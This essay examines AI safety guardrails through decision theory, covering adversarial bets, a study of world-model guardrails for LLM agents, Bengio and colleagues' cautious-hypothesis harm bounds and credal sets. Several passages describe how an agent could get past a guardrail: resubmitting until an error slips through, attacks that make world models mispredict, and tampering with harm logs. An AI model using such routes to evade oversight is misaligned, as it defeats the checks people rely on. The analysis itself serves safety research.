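There are two yes-or-no questions, and each is equally likely to have the answer yes or no. Omega asks Bob one of them. Bob can answer or refuse to bet. He gains 1.1 if he is right and loses 1 if he is wrong, so he calculates his expected gain as

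0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05

and accepts. But Omega can predict both the true answers and what Bob would say to each question, and it picks a question that Bob will get wrong if there is one. Bob would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time. His real expected gain is

0.25 × 1.1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475

per round. Gelb calls this a Dutch book, a series of bets that each look fair but together guarantee a loss. Strictly speaking, Bob still wins one round in four, so the loss is certain only in the long run.

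Bob is right that each question is a toss-up, but he is wrong about how Omega chooses the question. A guardrail can fail in the same way if its probabilities are accurate for typical actions but somebody deliberately picks actions for which they are wrong.

A Bayesian can reply that the fault lies with Bob's prior, not with Bayesianism. Bob assumed that Omega chooses the question independently of his answers, and he could have doubted this. If he gives probability *q* to the hypothesis that Omega chooses against him, his expected gain from betting is 0.05 − 0.525*q*, so he should refuse once *q* exceeds about 9.5%. He can also learn to refuse. If *q* starts at 1%, he would need about 18 rounds to reach that threshold, based on the expected log ratio, losing about 8.5 units along the way.

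Suspecting that Omega prefers hard questions isn't enough to make Bob refuse the bet. As long as he thinks the truth is unrelated to what he says, either "yes" or "no" must have a probability of at least one half, and betting on it looks profitable. To refuse, he has to believe that his saying "yes" makes "no" the more likely correct answer. Gelb finds this an odd causal structure for Bob to assume. It is less odd if Bob's answer is only evidence of what Omega predicted, since Omega chose the question based on that prediction. Bob could also choose his answer by tossing a coin after hearing the question. If Omega can't predict the coin, Bob wins half the time and really does gain 0.05 per round on average.

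The rejoinder is that a bounded agent can't in general model an opponent that models it. If Omega has a perfect model of Bob, a perfect model of Omega would give Bob a perfect model of himself. Bob can't have one, just as an AI system can't perfectly model a world that contains it. So the true world is missing from Bob's hypothesis class. (Infra-Bayesianism, whose hypotheses are sets of distributions, lets an agent refuse the bet without such a model.)

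A commenter on Gelb's essay objected that learning doesn't always require simulation. In the commenter's example, an unknown function takes a network of points and returns either the size of the largest group in which every point is linked to every other, or the size of the largest group with no links between its points. Both are very hard to compute for large networks. But a learner who can choose the network can identify the function by submitting one in which all *n* points are linked to each other and seeing whether the output is *n* or 1. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that no hypothesis class would contain an exact description of the real universe if people could write the class down and a learner could feasibly learn it.

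The objection seems right for this bet. Bob doesn't need a perfect model of Omega, since "Omega asks what I'll get wrong" is a very short hypothesis and predicts his losses well. The rejoinder is stronger against an opponent that adapts to what Bob learns. Omega might choose questions fairly for 100 rounds at low stakes. If Bob wins half of them, his suspicion falls from 1% to less than one in a hundred million, and Omega can then raise the stakes and start cheating. Bob could add the hypothesis that Omega cheats after round 100, but he would also need one for every other starting round and every other trick. An opponent who can predict which hypotheses he left out can cheat in one of the ways they describe.

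### Guardrails for language-model agents

Some recent guardrails for AI agents use a language model as the world model. Before the agent acts, the world model predicts the consequences and whether they would break a safety rule. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested three arrangements in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. In one, the agent received no predictions. In another, it could ask for a prediction but made its own decision. In the third, a gate blocked actions with a high predicted risk, and the agent had to revise and resubmit them.

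Four language models served as agents, each with the same model making its predictions. They worked in two simulated environments. HarnessAudit has digital office tasks with rules about permissions and private information, and IS-Bench has household tasks. The safety score for the digital tasks runs from 0 to 100. For the household tasks, the table gives the percentage of attempts in which the benchmark confirmed that the agent finished the task safely.

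| Agent | Digital: no prediction | Digital: optional advice | Digital: gate | Household: no prediction | Household: gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 26.0 |

The gate improved safety for every agent in the digital tasks, but for only one of the four in the household tasks. Optional advice made two of the agents less safe in the digital tasks. The gate also multiplied the amount of text the models processed by about 6.3 in the digital tasks and 3.2 in the household ones. GLM's score for completing digital tasks fell from 85.7 to 77.3.

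Zhao and colleagues also tested seven models' predictions separately, on recorded runs. A model could be accurate overall and still miss many of the risky actions. This happens easily when danger is rare. If 1% of actions are dangerous, a predictor that calls everything safe is 99% accurate. Several models also detected a much smaller share of the risks when predicting beyond the next action.

Better predictions didn't necessarily lead to safer behaviour. In one test with Qwen in the digital tasks, the gate used the observed outcome of a trial run of the action, in a separate copy of the environment, instead of a prediction. The safety score was 84.7, slightly below the 85.1 with ordinary predictions, and the completion score fell from 82.4 to 78.3. A trial run checks one action, but the agent can still break a rule later. Some agents also took a favourable forecast as confirmation of their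 existing plans. In one recorded case, an agent went ahead with a publication after a zero-risk forecast without checking further.

Worse predictions sometimes raised the safety score. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the world model's explanations with irrelevant text, Qwen's safety score rose by 3.5 points and its completion score fell by 10.5. They take this as evidence that safety gains need not come from the content of the predictions. But this change left the world model's risk judgement in place, so the gate, unlike the agent, still had useful information. When they also reversed the judgement, the safety score was 90.1 and the completion score was only 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few opportunities to break rules, so a high safety score is weak evidence that a guardrail can predict danger.

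The study didn't train agents to get past the guardrail, so it mostly measures how well the guardrail handles ordinary mistakes. But a guardrail that lets agents revise and resubmit gives them more chances to find one of its errors. If it misses one dangerous proposal in 20, and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten dangerous proposals gets through is about 40%. Deliberate attacks can succeed far more often. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers can make the world models used by AI agents mispredict with a success rate of up to 95%.

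## Does checking the most cautious plausible hypothesis help?

In the water example, averaging over hypotheses allowed a dangerous action because the trapped world had so little weight. One remedy is to act instead on the most alarming hypothesis that is still plausible given the data. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) worked out when this gives a guarantee in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*.

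The argument starts from a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the available data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. Averaging the members' estimates of harm amounts to a vote, which works if the correct member is in the majority. If only the correct member foresees an accident, the others outvote that member and the accident happens. Adopting the highest estimate that any member gives protects the committee, since this can't be lower than the correct member's. But real theories aren't equally plausible, and a large enough committee will always include somebody who expects disaster. So a guardrail needs a rule for how plausible a theory must be before its estimate counts.

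### Weighting harm by plausibility

The simplest rule, called the weighted rule here, multiplies each hypothesis's posterior probability by the probability of harm that hypothesis predicts for the proposed action. It then picks the hypothesis with the largest product and uses that hypothesis's predicted probability of harm as the estimate. In the water example, the products are 0.00099 for the safe world and 0.002 for the trapped one. The estimate is therefore the trapped world's 0.2, and the guardrail refuses the action that averaging allowed.

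Bengio and colleagues prove that after enough data this estimate is never below the true probability of harm. They assume that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that no two hypotheses predict them identically, and that the prior gives the true hypothesis a nonzero probability. With enough data, the true hypothesis has a higher posterior than any other. If the rule picks a different hypothesis, that one has a lower posterior but at least as large a product of posterior and harm probability, so it must assign harm a higher probability.

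This guarantee is weaker than it seems. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, and once the true hypothesis has the highest posterior, a guardrail could get the risk exactly right by using the most probable hypothesis. Caution is useful before that point, when the theorem guarantees nothing. For example, suppose earlier operators raised the pressure four times and nobody was hurt, which happens 41% of the time in the trapped world. The weighted rule then switches to the safe world and approves the fifth rise.

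The assumption that hypotheses predict the observations differently is also a serious restriction. It fails if the controller has only observed normal pressure, which leaves the trapped world's probability at 1%. The weighted rule still rejects the action, but only because a 20% risk is so large. If the trapped world's risk were 5%, its product would be 0.0005 and the rule would pick the safe world. No amount of data from normal operation would then stop the rule from approving an action five times as dangerous as the specification allows.

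### A shortlist that keeps the truth

An AI agent's observations are rarely independent draws, because its actions affect what it sees next. Bengio and colleagues have a second result that doesn't assume independence. It relies on a limit to how far the posterior probability of the true hypothesis can fall.

Let *W* be 1 divided by the posterior of the true hypothesis. If the data really do come from that hypothesis, *W* never increases on average, which makes it what mathematicians call a supermartingale. In the trapped world, *W* starts at 100. A pressure rise hurts somebody with probability 0.2, in which case *W* falls to 1.495. Otherwise it rises to about 124.63. The average is

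0.2 × 1.495 + 0.8 × 124.63 ≈ 100

so it hasn't changed. Bengio and colleagues compare *W* to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from. Suppose an investor buys at 100 and plans to sell if the price ever reaches 2,000. The chance of that can be at most one in 20, or the plan would make money on average. In general, for any δ between 0 and 1,

with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the truth never falls below δ × its prior

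This holds at all times at once, and in general the limit can't be improved. In one of their examples, the true hypothesis gives a particular first observation a probability of only δ, a rival hypothesis gives it probability 1, and the two make the same predictions afterwards. If that observation occurs, the true hypothesis immediately loses most of its weight and never recovers it.

The guardrail can now keep a shortlist. It ranks the hypotheses by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and everything ranked above it. The estimate is the highest probability of harm that any hypothesis on the shortlist predicts. If

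α < δ × the prior of the truth

then with probability at least 1 − δ the truth is always on the shortlist, and the estimate is never below the true probability of harm.

In the water example with δ = 0.05, α has to be below 0.0005. If it is just below, the trapped world drops off the shortlist only after 14 harmless pressure rises in a row, compared with four for the weighted rule. In the trapped world, a run of 14 has a probability of 4.4%, just inside the permitted 5%. (The weighted rule also has a bound for dependent data, but it divides the largest product by δ times the prior of the truth. Before any data, this gives 0.002 ÷ 0.0005 = 4, which is useless as a limit on a probability.)

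### The price of a small α

To choose α, engineers need to know how much prior weight they gave the true hypothesis, without knowing which one it is. If they think that weight may be as low as one in a million, then for δ = 0.05 they must set α below 5 in 100 million. A shortlist with that α can hold 20 million equally plausible hypotheses, and any one of them can block an action.

One in a million is also too high for a realistic prior. Suppose the hypotheses are computer programs, and each extra bit of length halves the prior. A 20-bit program then has a prior of about one in a million, but 20 bits are too few to describe a city's water network. A 1,000-bit program has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰¹.

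Data may never rule out the hypotheses that make the guardrail overcautious. One such hypothesis is that from next Tuesday any change in pressure will burst the main. Until Tuesday it fits the data exactly as well as the hypothesis that changes are safe, so its probability relative to that hypothesis doesn't fall. If it is on the shortlist, the guardrail will block every change from Tuesday on, which prevents the observations that could refute it. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as their first open problem and suggest giving the agent a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour.

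The suggestion comes from an earlier design by Cohen and Hutter, one of whom also co-authored the bounds. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that keeps a set of plausible world models and follows the policy with the best worst-case expected reward over that set. A single parameter controls the size of the set and therefore how pessimistic the agent is.

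Cohen and Hutter's agent uses hypotheses like the one about Tuesday. For an event that has never happened, the agent can consider a model that matches the true world until the event occurs and predicts no reward afterwards. No data can refute this model before the event, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, avoid causing it. The agent's designers don't have to foresee the event or recognise it as dangerous.

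Pessimism also discourages exploration, so the agent sometimes hands control to a mentor, who may be a human. In the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control goes to zero. But nothing comparable protects against the mentor causing a disaster, and the guarantee still depends on a suitable class of models.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their rules in a simulated gambling problem. In each episode, an agent chooses repeatedly among ten arms, each described by ten yes-or-no features. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that are on a hidden list, and each reward also includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent knows the arms' features, starts with equal probabilities on all 1,024 possible lists, and learns from the rewards. It tends to choose arms with higher expected rewards.

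If a reward exceeds a fixed level, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. This imitates situations where something a user wants more of, such as profit, conflicts with safety. The level is about 4.1, the average reward of the best arm in a typical episode. An episode lasts at most 25 steps.

A guardrail forbids any arm whose estimated probability of an explosion is above a threshold *C*. If it forbids all ten arms, the episode ends. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes with four guardrails. One of them uses the true hidden list and serves as a standard of comparison.

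| Guardrail | Explosions and reward |
|---|---|
| Cheating | Almost no explosions if *C* is small enough, many at *C* = 0.1 |
| Averaging | No explosions at small *C*, frequent ones at larger *C*, generally less reward than cheating |
| Weighted rule | Few explosions and little reward |
| Shortlist, α near 0 | Few explosions and little reward, even at larger *C* |
| Shortlist, middling α | Similar to averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
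| Shortlist, α near 1 | Frequent explosions, with more reward until early explosions start to reduce it |

Even perfect knowledge of the risk doesn't prevent explosions at *C* = 0.1, because small risks add up. An agent that takes a 10% risk at each of 25 steps has a 93% chance of an explosion.

The shortlist's poor reward at small α follows from its guarantee. Each list has a prior of 1/1,024, so for δ = 0.05 the theorem requires α to be below about 0.00005. With α that small, the shortlist at the first step contains all 1,024 lists, including the one on which every feature adds reward. At *C* = 0.1, the guardrail can then allow only arms with at most two of the ten features. In about 57% of episodes no arm meets this limit, and the episode ends before the agent acts.

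The theorem guarantees nothing in this experiment when α is above about 0.001, which presumably includes the middling values that did about as well as averaging. In a separate test, the agent chose arms at random without a guardrail, and Bengio and colleagues checked how often the shortlist's estimate was at least as high as the true risk. For larger α, it was high enough much more often than the theorem requires. But for arms with a true risk of 50%, a large α usually gave an underestimate. The good overall record came from less dangerous arms, where underestimates matter less.

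### When the truth is not on the list

The hidden list is always one of the 1,024 that the agent considers, so the experiment can't show what happens when the model is misspecified. In the machine example, where the model is misspecified, the odds after 200 runs are typically about 27,000 to 1 in favor of theory A, which understates the harm a hundredfold, over theory B, which states it correctly.

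The weighted rule compares roughly 1 × 0.0001 for theory A with 0.000037 × 0.01 for theory B, so it picks A and gives a harm probability of 0.0001. The shortlist with α = 0.001 also keeps only A, because B's posterior is far below α. Both rules therefore approve a machine that is ten times as dangerous as the specification allows.

Here, caution delays approval. On the same expected path, an averaging guardrail approves the machine after about 45 runs, the weighted rule after about 90, and the shortlist after about 135. Each tenfold reduction in α adds only about 45 more runs. At α = 0, the guardrail would always refuse because the shortlist would never drop theory B, but this works only because B happens to be right about the harm. If both theories understated the harm, no value of α would help.

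The theorem gives no guarantee here, so this case doesn't contradict it. A missing truth has a prior of zero, so α would have to be less than zero. Bengio and colleagues note that, for independent data, their convergence result can be adapted to a missing truth, but like Berk's theorem it then establishes only that the posterior will converge to theory A.

Of the open problems that Bengio and colleagues list, the one about partial theories addresses this most directly. A complete theory of the world is too large to compute with. People assessing a dangerous plan instead tell cautious stories about particular things that could go wrong, such as corrosion where no sensor reaches, and leave the rest of the world undescribed. Bounds based on such stories might not need a prior that gives weight to a model that is correct about everything. Bengio and colleagues propose this research direction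 but don't derive such a bound.

### Recorded harm and real harm

Even if the true hypothesis is among those it considers, a guardrail has to learn what counts as harm from records. Bengio and colleagues consider two hypotheses that differ only in when the harm variable is 1: in one, when harm has occurred, and in the other, when the recording system registers harm. As long as the recording system works, the two hypotheses predict identical data, so their relative weights don't change and the guardrail can't learn which one its designers meant.

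Suppose somebody is hurt but the log records no harm. The data then favour the wrong hypothesis. The hypothesis about recorded harm predicted this entry, while the hypothesis about real harm predicted a different one and may lose most of its weight. An agent that can tamper with the log could therefore lead the guardrail to treat tampering as harmless.

The shortlist offers some protection. If α is small enough, both hypotheses will very probably stay on it until the first failure. If the hypothesis about real harm also counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can refuse the first act of tampering, because it uses the more alarming of the two estimates. This protection ends after the first failure, whatever the cause. The water company's log that records only one injury in twenty failed long ago, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

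According to a forum post about the paper, also called *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, trustworthy harm estimates would probably require a solution to "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI system to report what it has inferred, not just what a human would conclude. The post describes the aim as "a safety case involving proofs", which is more modest than a formal proof of safety.

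### Approximating the posterior

The theorems use exact posteriors, which Bengio and colleagues would in practice estimate with a neural network. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio points out that such estimates can approach the exact posterior as computing power grows, without more data. More computing power could therefore make the guardrail safer, contrary to the usual worry that more powerful AI is more dangerous. But this doesn't help in the machine example, because the exact posterior is itself the problem, and a better approximation only leads the guardrail to theory A more reliably.

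The shortlist is also harder to approximate than an average. An average hardly changes if the network is wrong about a hypothesis with a tiny weight. But whether the shortlist includes that hypothesis depends on whether its weight is above α, which may be a few parts in 100 million, and any hypothesis on the shortlist can block an action by itself. The guardrail also has to search for the most alarming hypothesis every time it checks an action.

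Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for the network's errors. They worry that the agent proposing actions could learn to find loopholes in the risk estimator. A bound that holds for the exact posterior does not protect against an action chosen because the network misjudges its risk.

### LawZero's work in 2026

Bengio has since continued this research at LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit where he is scientific director. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety argument for "Scientist AI", a system that would estimate the probability of statements in ordinary language. Its training data would distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true". Training would never reward a prediction for its effects on the world, so that the predictor has no incentive to steer events.

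They would use this predictor as a guardrail without searching for a cautious hypothesis. The guardrail withholds an output if releasing it, rather than abstaining, would raise the predicted log odds of harm by at least a threshold amount. These predictions approximate the posterior predictive probability, so the design again averages over hypotheses, with a threshold low enough to allow for estimation errors.

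In the water example, this can miss a large increase in risk. Suppose that leaving the pressure alone has a 0.001 chance of harm in either world. Raising it increases the averaged log odds by about 1.1, so a guardrail with a threshold of 2 would approve the change, even though the real increase in the trapped world is about 5.5.

The main theorem of *Safety from Honesty* is about a different danger, that training accidentally produces a predictor that systematically understates harm. It bounds the probability of this by the product of two quantities: the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with a similar training loss, and the factor by which training might increase that share. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that both should be small, but say that neither can be computed directly in practice.

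They acknowledge that the theorem measures danger by the posterior's own predictions and doesn't show whether the posterior recognises the relevant hazards. They also have to assume that a system using the exact posterior would be safe over a whole deployment, because many individually acceptable releases could add up to a large risk. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) likewise describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and says it doesn't by itself cover one-off honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

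The 2026 paper still requires the true world to be in the hypothesis class. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues defend this requirement by making the class enormous. It includes causal models of any length written in natural language, mathematics or computer code, so it should be able to express every known scientific theory. This reasonably answers the objection that engineers will forget to mention the valves. But their prior gives exponentially less weight to longer descriptions, so a complicated truth may be in the class with too little weight to affect the average in practice. Gelb's objection also remains, because a class can contain a hypothesis that no feasible learner could compute with.

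One of their examples is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of them. If each error had a probability of 1% and the errors were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But an error in the theorem is a departure from the posterior. If the posterior gives almost no weight to the way these users come to harm, a predictor that matches it perfectly could misjudge all 10,000 messages and still not count as dangerous under the theorem.

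## What changes when one prior is replaced by a set?

The cautious guardrails of Bengio and colleagues still start from a single prior, so somebody has to set the trapped world's weight at 0.01 rather than 0.02 or 0.1. An engineer with no statistics on hidden corrosion may be willing to say only that the weight lies between 0 and 0.1. That belief can be represented directly by a credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions used in place of a single distribution. "Convex" means that the set contains every weighted average of any two of its members. "Closed" means that it includes its boundary, so it always has a worst member.

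The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a set of priors to a committee. Each member has precise opinions about everything, and the committee as a whole represents one person's beliefs.

### A limit on the upper probability

If the trapped world has weight *w*, the predictive probability of harm from the pressure rise is

0.2 × *w* + 0.001 × (1 − *w*) = 0.001 + 0.199*w*

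As *w* goes from 0 to 0.1, the probability of harm rises from 0.001 to 0.0209. These are the lower and upper probabilities of harm. The lower and upper expectations of any quantity are likewise the smallest and largest expected values it has over the credal set.

The specification changes from "the probability of harm is at most 1%" to "the upper probability of harm is at most 1%", so the probability of harm must be at most 1% under every distribution in the set. The upper probability here is 0.0209, more than twice the limit, so the guardrail rejects the pressure rise it allowed when the weight was exactly 0.01.

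A controller that chooses among actions also needs a way to rank them. Under the maximin rule, it chooses the action with the highest worst-case expected utility over the credal set. With a gain of 1 from the pressure rise and a loss of 50 from a harm, acting has an expected utility of between −0.045 and 0.95, while doing nothing has 0. The controller therefore leaves the pressure alone, but by a small margin. It still needs the specification, because the maximin rule can favor an action that the specification forbids. If the engineers were sure that *w* is at most 0.07, the upper probability of harm would be 0.015, still over the limit, but the worst-case expected utility of acting would be 0.25, so a controller using only the maximin rule would act.

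The extra computation is small here. An expected value changes linearly with the distribution, so its highest and lowest values occur at corners of the set, and this set has two. A set over thousands of hypotheses can have an enormous number of corners, but if the engineers describe it by a range for each weight, linear programming, a standard method, finds the worst case without listing them all.

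Sets can also replace a doubtful assumption of independence. If two redundant sensors each fail one time in a thousand and nobody knows whether their failures are related, the probability that both fail can be anything from 0 to 0.001. The upper probability is a thousand times what independence would give.

The upper probability of 0.0209 bounds only the long-run rate of harm over many separate mains, if at most a tenth of them are corroded. It does not bound the risk in the trapped world, which is 0.2. With a limit of 3%, this guardrail would approve the pressure rise, and a city in the trapped world would face almost seven times the permitted risk. Every distribution in the set also still omits the possibility that a downstream valve is wired backwards.

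### Unweighted hypotheses and equal weights

The engineers can bound the risk in whichever of the two worlds is real by leaving the hypotheses unweighted, so that *w* can be anything from 0 to 1.

| Weight on the trapped world | Probability of harm | Expected utility of acting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.85 |
| From 0 to 0.1 | 0.001 to 0.0209 | −0.045 to 0.95 |
| From 0 to 1 | 0.001 to 0.2 | −9 to 0.95 |

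Martin (2023), in *Fisher's underworld and the behavioral—statistical reliability balance in scientific inference*, calls this last case a vacuous prior. Each hypothesis keeps its precise probabilities, but the lower expectation is the smallest value any hypothesis gives, rather than an average across them. Dalrymple and colleagues want to treat human behaviour this way.

Giving every hypothesis the same weight is different from using a set of priors. With *w* at one half, the predictive probability of harm is about 0.1, which is as definite a claim as any other. That probability also depends on how the hypotheses are listed. If the engineers split the safe world into one hypothesis for old sound pipes and another for new sound pipes, equal weights give the trapped world a third instead of a half, even though nobody has learned anything about the pipes.

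Continuous quantities have the same problem. Suppose a corroding main will last between one and ten more years. If all durations are equally likely, the chance that it fails within two years is 11%. Engineers could equally well describe the main by its corrosion rate, the share of its wall that it loses each year, which lies between 0.1 and 1. If all rates are equally likely, the chance that it fails within two years is 56%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a real example from climate science, in which the two quantities are how long ice stays in a cloud and how fast it falls.

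Two "uniform" priors can even differ in whether they allow learning. If a learner considers all biases of a coin equally likely, then after ten heads in a row it will assign probability 11/12 to another head. A learner that considers all sequences of heads and tails equally likely will always assign probability 1/2 to heads on the next flip, whatever the earlier flips were.

The set of all distributions over the main's lifetime gives a probability of 0 to 1 for failure within two years, whichever scale the engineers use. This fairly represents knowing nothing, but no action that depends on the main lasting two years could pass a check based on it. Rinard's *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* raises two further objections to spreading belief over the whole interval. First, it conflicts with plausible judgements about which of two claims deserves more confidence. For example, a person should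 be more confident that a thoroughly tested pipe is sound than that an unexamined one is, yet a set spread from 0 to 1 includes a distribution that gives the unexamined pipe a probability of 1 of being sound. Second, it can prevent learning, since a distribution that gives the trapped world zero weight will continue to do so whatever the data. A useful set has to be narrower, and someone must decide by how much.

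### Ellsberg's urn

Sets would be of less interest if a single distribution could represent every reasonable attitude to uncertainty. Daniel Ellsberg proposed a counterexample in 1961. An urn contains 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Somebody draws one marble, and each bet pays 1 or nothing:

| Bet | Red | Blue | Yellow | Lower expectation |
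|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| II | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| III | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| IV | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

Many people prefer bet I to bet II and bet IV to bet III, but no single distribution fits both preferences. An expected-utility maximiser who prefers I to II must think red is more likely than blue. If the same person also prefers IV to III, they must think blue or yellow is more likely than red or yellow, and so blue is more likely than red. The maximin rule fits both preferences if the set allows any probability of blue from 0 to 2/3, as the last column shows.

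This is evidence about how people choose, and their choices could be mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites experiments that found the pattern to be rarer than researchers usually suppose. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) explain the pattern without sets of priors. In real life, someone who offers a bet often has an advantage, so people apply a rule of thumb that assumes the odds can be manipulated. If they are right, the preferences are misplaced for an honest urn but would work well against Omega, who does manipulate which question gets asked.

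### What Levi and Walley thought belief was

The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley based their case for sets on the nature of evidence rather than on people's choices. They argued that some evidence doesn't support any particular probability. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, illustrates this view before attacking it. A stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a smaller tube of toothpaste. There are no relevant statistics and no obvious symmetry from which to work out how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, and a faster computer wouldn't help.

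Levi distinguished this from having a precise probability that one can't identify. His account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, separates what a person takes to be certain from the rule that determines which probabilities that knowledge supports. A person can be clear about both and still decline to choose a number, because any choice would be "unwarranted and arbitrary". Ellsberg's preferences make sense only with this kind of indeterminacy, because if the person had a precise probability for blue but couldn't identify it, one of the two choices would still be a mistake.

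Walley described belief through prices. The lower expectation of a gamble is the most a person would pay for it, and the upper expectation is the least they would sell it for. Take a ticket that pays 1 if the pressure rise hurts somebody. With *w* between 0 and 0.1, the engineer would buy it for up to 0.001, sell it for 0.0209 or more, and do neither at prices in between. Someone with a single probability of 0.003 has to accept at least one side of the bet at any price. Walley required that the prices be coherent, meaning roughly that they can't add up to a sure loss and that no combination of acceptable deals would justify paying more for a gamble than its stated buying price. As Martin notes, coherent prices match the lower expectations of some closed convex set of probabilities, so Walley's prices and a credal set describe the same beliefs.

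Defenders of single probabilities reply that they can represent thin evidence by how easily a probability changes. Under Laplace's rule, an untossed coin and one that has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses both have a probability of 1/2 of landing heads next. One more head moves the first to 0.67 and the second only to 0.505. Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, argues that most people already accept some imprecision, so only its degree is in dispute. A commenter answered that a figure like 0.50496847 sounds silly because the extra digits suggest a stability that the estimate lacks, and that this is not a flaw in precise probabilities themselves. The coin example does show that a single prior can represent the difference in evidence, but that difference does not affect a one-off decision. The same bet on either coin has the same expected utility, and a guardrail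 that compares 0.003 with 0.01 does not take into account how much evidence lies behind the 0.003.

Martin (2026) goes further. In *Statistics, imprecise probabilities, and possibilistic inferential models*, a lecture series, he holds that probabilities inferred from data must be imprecise to be reliable. His earlier paper connects reliability with a story by Ronald Fisher. In the story, one person accepts bets against rolling an ace at odds of 4 to 1. A second person knows something about the box the die came from and bets that the first will lose money in the long run. Martin calls a statistical method invulnerable if, roughly, no such second bettor can profit from its errors. He proves that a suitable extension of Bayes' rule to sets is invulnerable, but he considers it too conservative and looks for ways to relax it.

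### Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem

None of this yet gives a reason to act on the worst case. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler supplied one in *Maximin expected utility theory with non-unique prior* (1989). Savage had proved that a person whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility under one prior. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved a counterpart for sets. In their setting a person can mix two actions by using a randomising device with known odds, such as a fair coin, to pick between them. They used six axioms:

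| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Weak order | The person can rank any two actions, and the rankings are consistent: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is better than B and some other mixture of them is worse. |
| Monotonicity | An action with an outcome at least as good in every possible state of the world is at least as good overall. |
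| Non-degeneracy | The person is not indifferent between all actions. |
| Certainty independence | Mixing two actions, in the same proportion, with an outcome that is the same in every state does not change which is better. |
| Uncertainty aversion | If two actions are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. |

A person's preferences satisfy all six conditions exactly when, for some utility function and some closed convex set of priors, the person ranks actions by their lowest expected utility over the set. The preferences determine the set uniquely.

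Certainty independence is the axiom that departs from Savage. The standard theory requires that mixing two actions with *any* third action leave their ranking unchanged. The corresponding axiom in Savage's own system is the sure-thing principle, which requires that a comparison of two actions ignore the states in which their outcomes are the same. Ellsberg's preferences violate this principle. Bets I and II both pay nothing on yellow, and changing that common payment to 1 turns them into bets III and IV and reverses the preference.

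Mixing bets shows why someone might reject the stronger axiom. Under the maximin rule, a bet on red is worth 1/3 and a bet on blue is worth 0. Suppose a fair coin decides between each of these bets and a bet on yellow. The mixture of blue and yellow wins a third of the time whatever the urn contains, so it is worth 1/3. The mixture of red and yellow is worth only 1/6, because there may be no yellow marbles. The ranking reverses because the bets on blue and yellow hedge each other. If the urn has fewer blue marbles, it has more yellow ones. An outcome that is the same in every state can't hedge anything, so Gilboa and Schmeidler keep independence only for mixtures with such outcomes.

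The first axiom matters for a guardrail because a guardrail has to reach a decision. Levi and Walley allow a person to have no preference between two options without thinking them equally good. In the water example, raising the pressure is better than leaving it alone under some priors in the set and worse under others. If the two options were equally good, increasing the gain from 1 to 1.01 would break the tie. Here the conflict remains, because the worst expected utility only rises from −0.045 to −0.035, which is still negative. The maximin rule resolves such conflicts by using the most pessimistic prior.

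The theorem does not guarantee that the set of priors is good. It derives the set from the person's preferences, so someone with foolish preferences may satisfy all six axioms and still have a set that excludes the truth.

### Ingrid's answer to Omega

In the bet against Omega, Bob lost an average of 0.475 per round because Omega chose the question he would get wrong. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* compares him with Ingrid, who uses a credal set. She agrees that the four combinations of true answers are equally likely, but her set contains every way Omega could choose the question.

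Suppose she plans to answer "yes" to either question. Her set includes this distribution:

| True answers to the two questions | Probability | Omega asks | Ingrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 1/4 | Either | Wins 1.1 |
| Yes, no | 1/4 | The second | Loses 1 |
| No, yes | 1/4 | The first | Loses 1 |
| No, no | 1/4 | Either | Loses 1 |

Her expected gain is −0.475, the same as Bob's. Any other pair of fixed answers has an equally bad worst case, under a distribution in which Omega picks a question whose answer in that pair is wrong. Refusing is worth 0 under every distribution, so refusing is the maximin choice.

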